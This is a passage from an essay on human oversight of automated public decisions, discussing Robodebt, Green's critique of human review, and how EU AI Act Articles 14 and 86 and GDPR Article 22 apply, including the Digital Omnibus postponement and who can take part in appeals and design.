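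Institutions can rubber-stamp decisions too. An elected government's Cabinet approved Robodebt as a budget measure, and several inquiries by oversight bodies failed to end it. Green could plausibly answer that the Cabinet never had to publish a justification, and that if it had, welfare lawyers would have objected to "divide by 26" within days. But a council that receives forty long reports a year may skim them, as tired programmers skim permission requests.

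These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't answer Green's practical demand that an agency should have to show that its reviewers catch errors before it counts them as a safeguard. The coding study in which testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands is a good reason to insist on that. Testing the reviewers would not have helped if they were applying an unlawful rule, so an agency has to decide first whether to use the system at all, as Green proposes.

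### What European law requires

Three provisions of EU law cover different moments in a decision.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Decisions with significant effects based on most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Main duty falls on | The company that develops the system | The organisation that uses it | The organisation responsible for the data |
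| Takes effect | During design and use | After the decision | Limits the decision itself; human review usually follows it |
| Gives the affected person | Nothing directly | An explanation | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest |

**Article 14** is a design rule that requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either through product features or through measures the developer specifies for the user. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override an output or stop the system. Green's evidence suggests that awareness won't be enough, since the bias persists even after training. The article also doesn't set a detection rate that overseers have to reach.

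For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the article also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This might have helped the man in Detroit, although both people could have made the same mistake if they had looked at the same blurry picture.

**Article 86** gives the affected person a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It doesn't entitle her to a new decision, but an explanation can make an appeal possible. If our student had received a letter with the line "we divided your yearly income by 26", she would have known exactly what to dispute.

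**Article 22** of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, predates the AI Act and applies whether or not a system counts as AI. That matters for a scheme like Robodebt, because the AI Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

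The loophole that Green describes, the word "solely", is narrower than it looks. European regulators warn in their guidance that if people almost always agree with the system, its decisions may count as solely automated. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

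The dates for the AI Act changed this summer. As Cooley reports, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new schedule for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
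- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules

Article 14 is in the postponed part of the Act, so its design duties don't apply yet. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 86 is in chapter IX, so it seems to have kept its original date. But Article 86 concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classing them are postponed. An organisation could argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until December 2027, and a court may have to settle the question.

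The GDPR has applied since 2018. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

### Openness, delay and the ability to take part

Whether openness conflicts with privacy depends largely on what an agency publishes. The Royal Commission recommended making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing a rule such as "divide by 26" reveals nothing about any recipient. Publishing tribunal decisions is riskier because they may describe a person's income, family and health, and in a small town removing the name may not be enough to conceal who the person is. Some rules, such as the signs that trigger a fraud check, also become less useful once people know them. Lee and colleagues considered this risk for food donations and thought it was small because each model votes on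 many unpredictable cases, but they hadn't tested this in practice.

Reviewing decisions before they take effect causes delay, and who bears the harm varies. If every new benefit claim has to wait for a reviewer, an applicant may be unable to pay her rent, whereas a department loses very little if a six-year-old debt waits another month. A checkpoint is therefore easier to justify before the state takes money than before it pays money out. The Commission applied similar reasoning to appeals when it recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this.

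Participation also takes time. In Pittsburgh, participants were asked to attend four or five sessions, many of them an hour or longer, and were paid $10 an hour. A third didn't finish. Volunteers needed a car and free time to be involved with the charity, while many of the people who receive the food lack a regular phone or email address. All but one person in the group were white. An open invitation will tend to attract people who already have time and confidence.

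The same inequality affects appeals. Green notes that a right to human review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed and who may not know the right exists. The Commission recommended more face-to-face help, a record of circumstances that make it hard for a person to respond, and attention to legal aid funding. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

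One way round unequal capacity is to let organisations speak for the people affected. The Commission wanted the government to consult the main advocacy bodies before it changes the social security system. This is faster than asking everyone, and advocates know the rules. But representatives can be wrong about the people they represent. The food charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. They then saw from the volunteers' models that some volunteers gave recipients' needs just as much weight, and one employee realised she had mainly been hearing from the people who complained.
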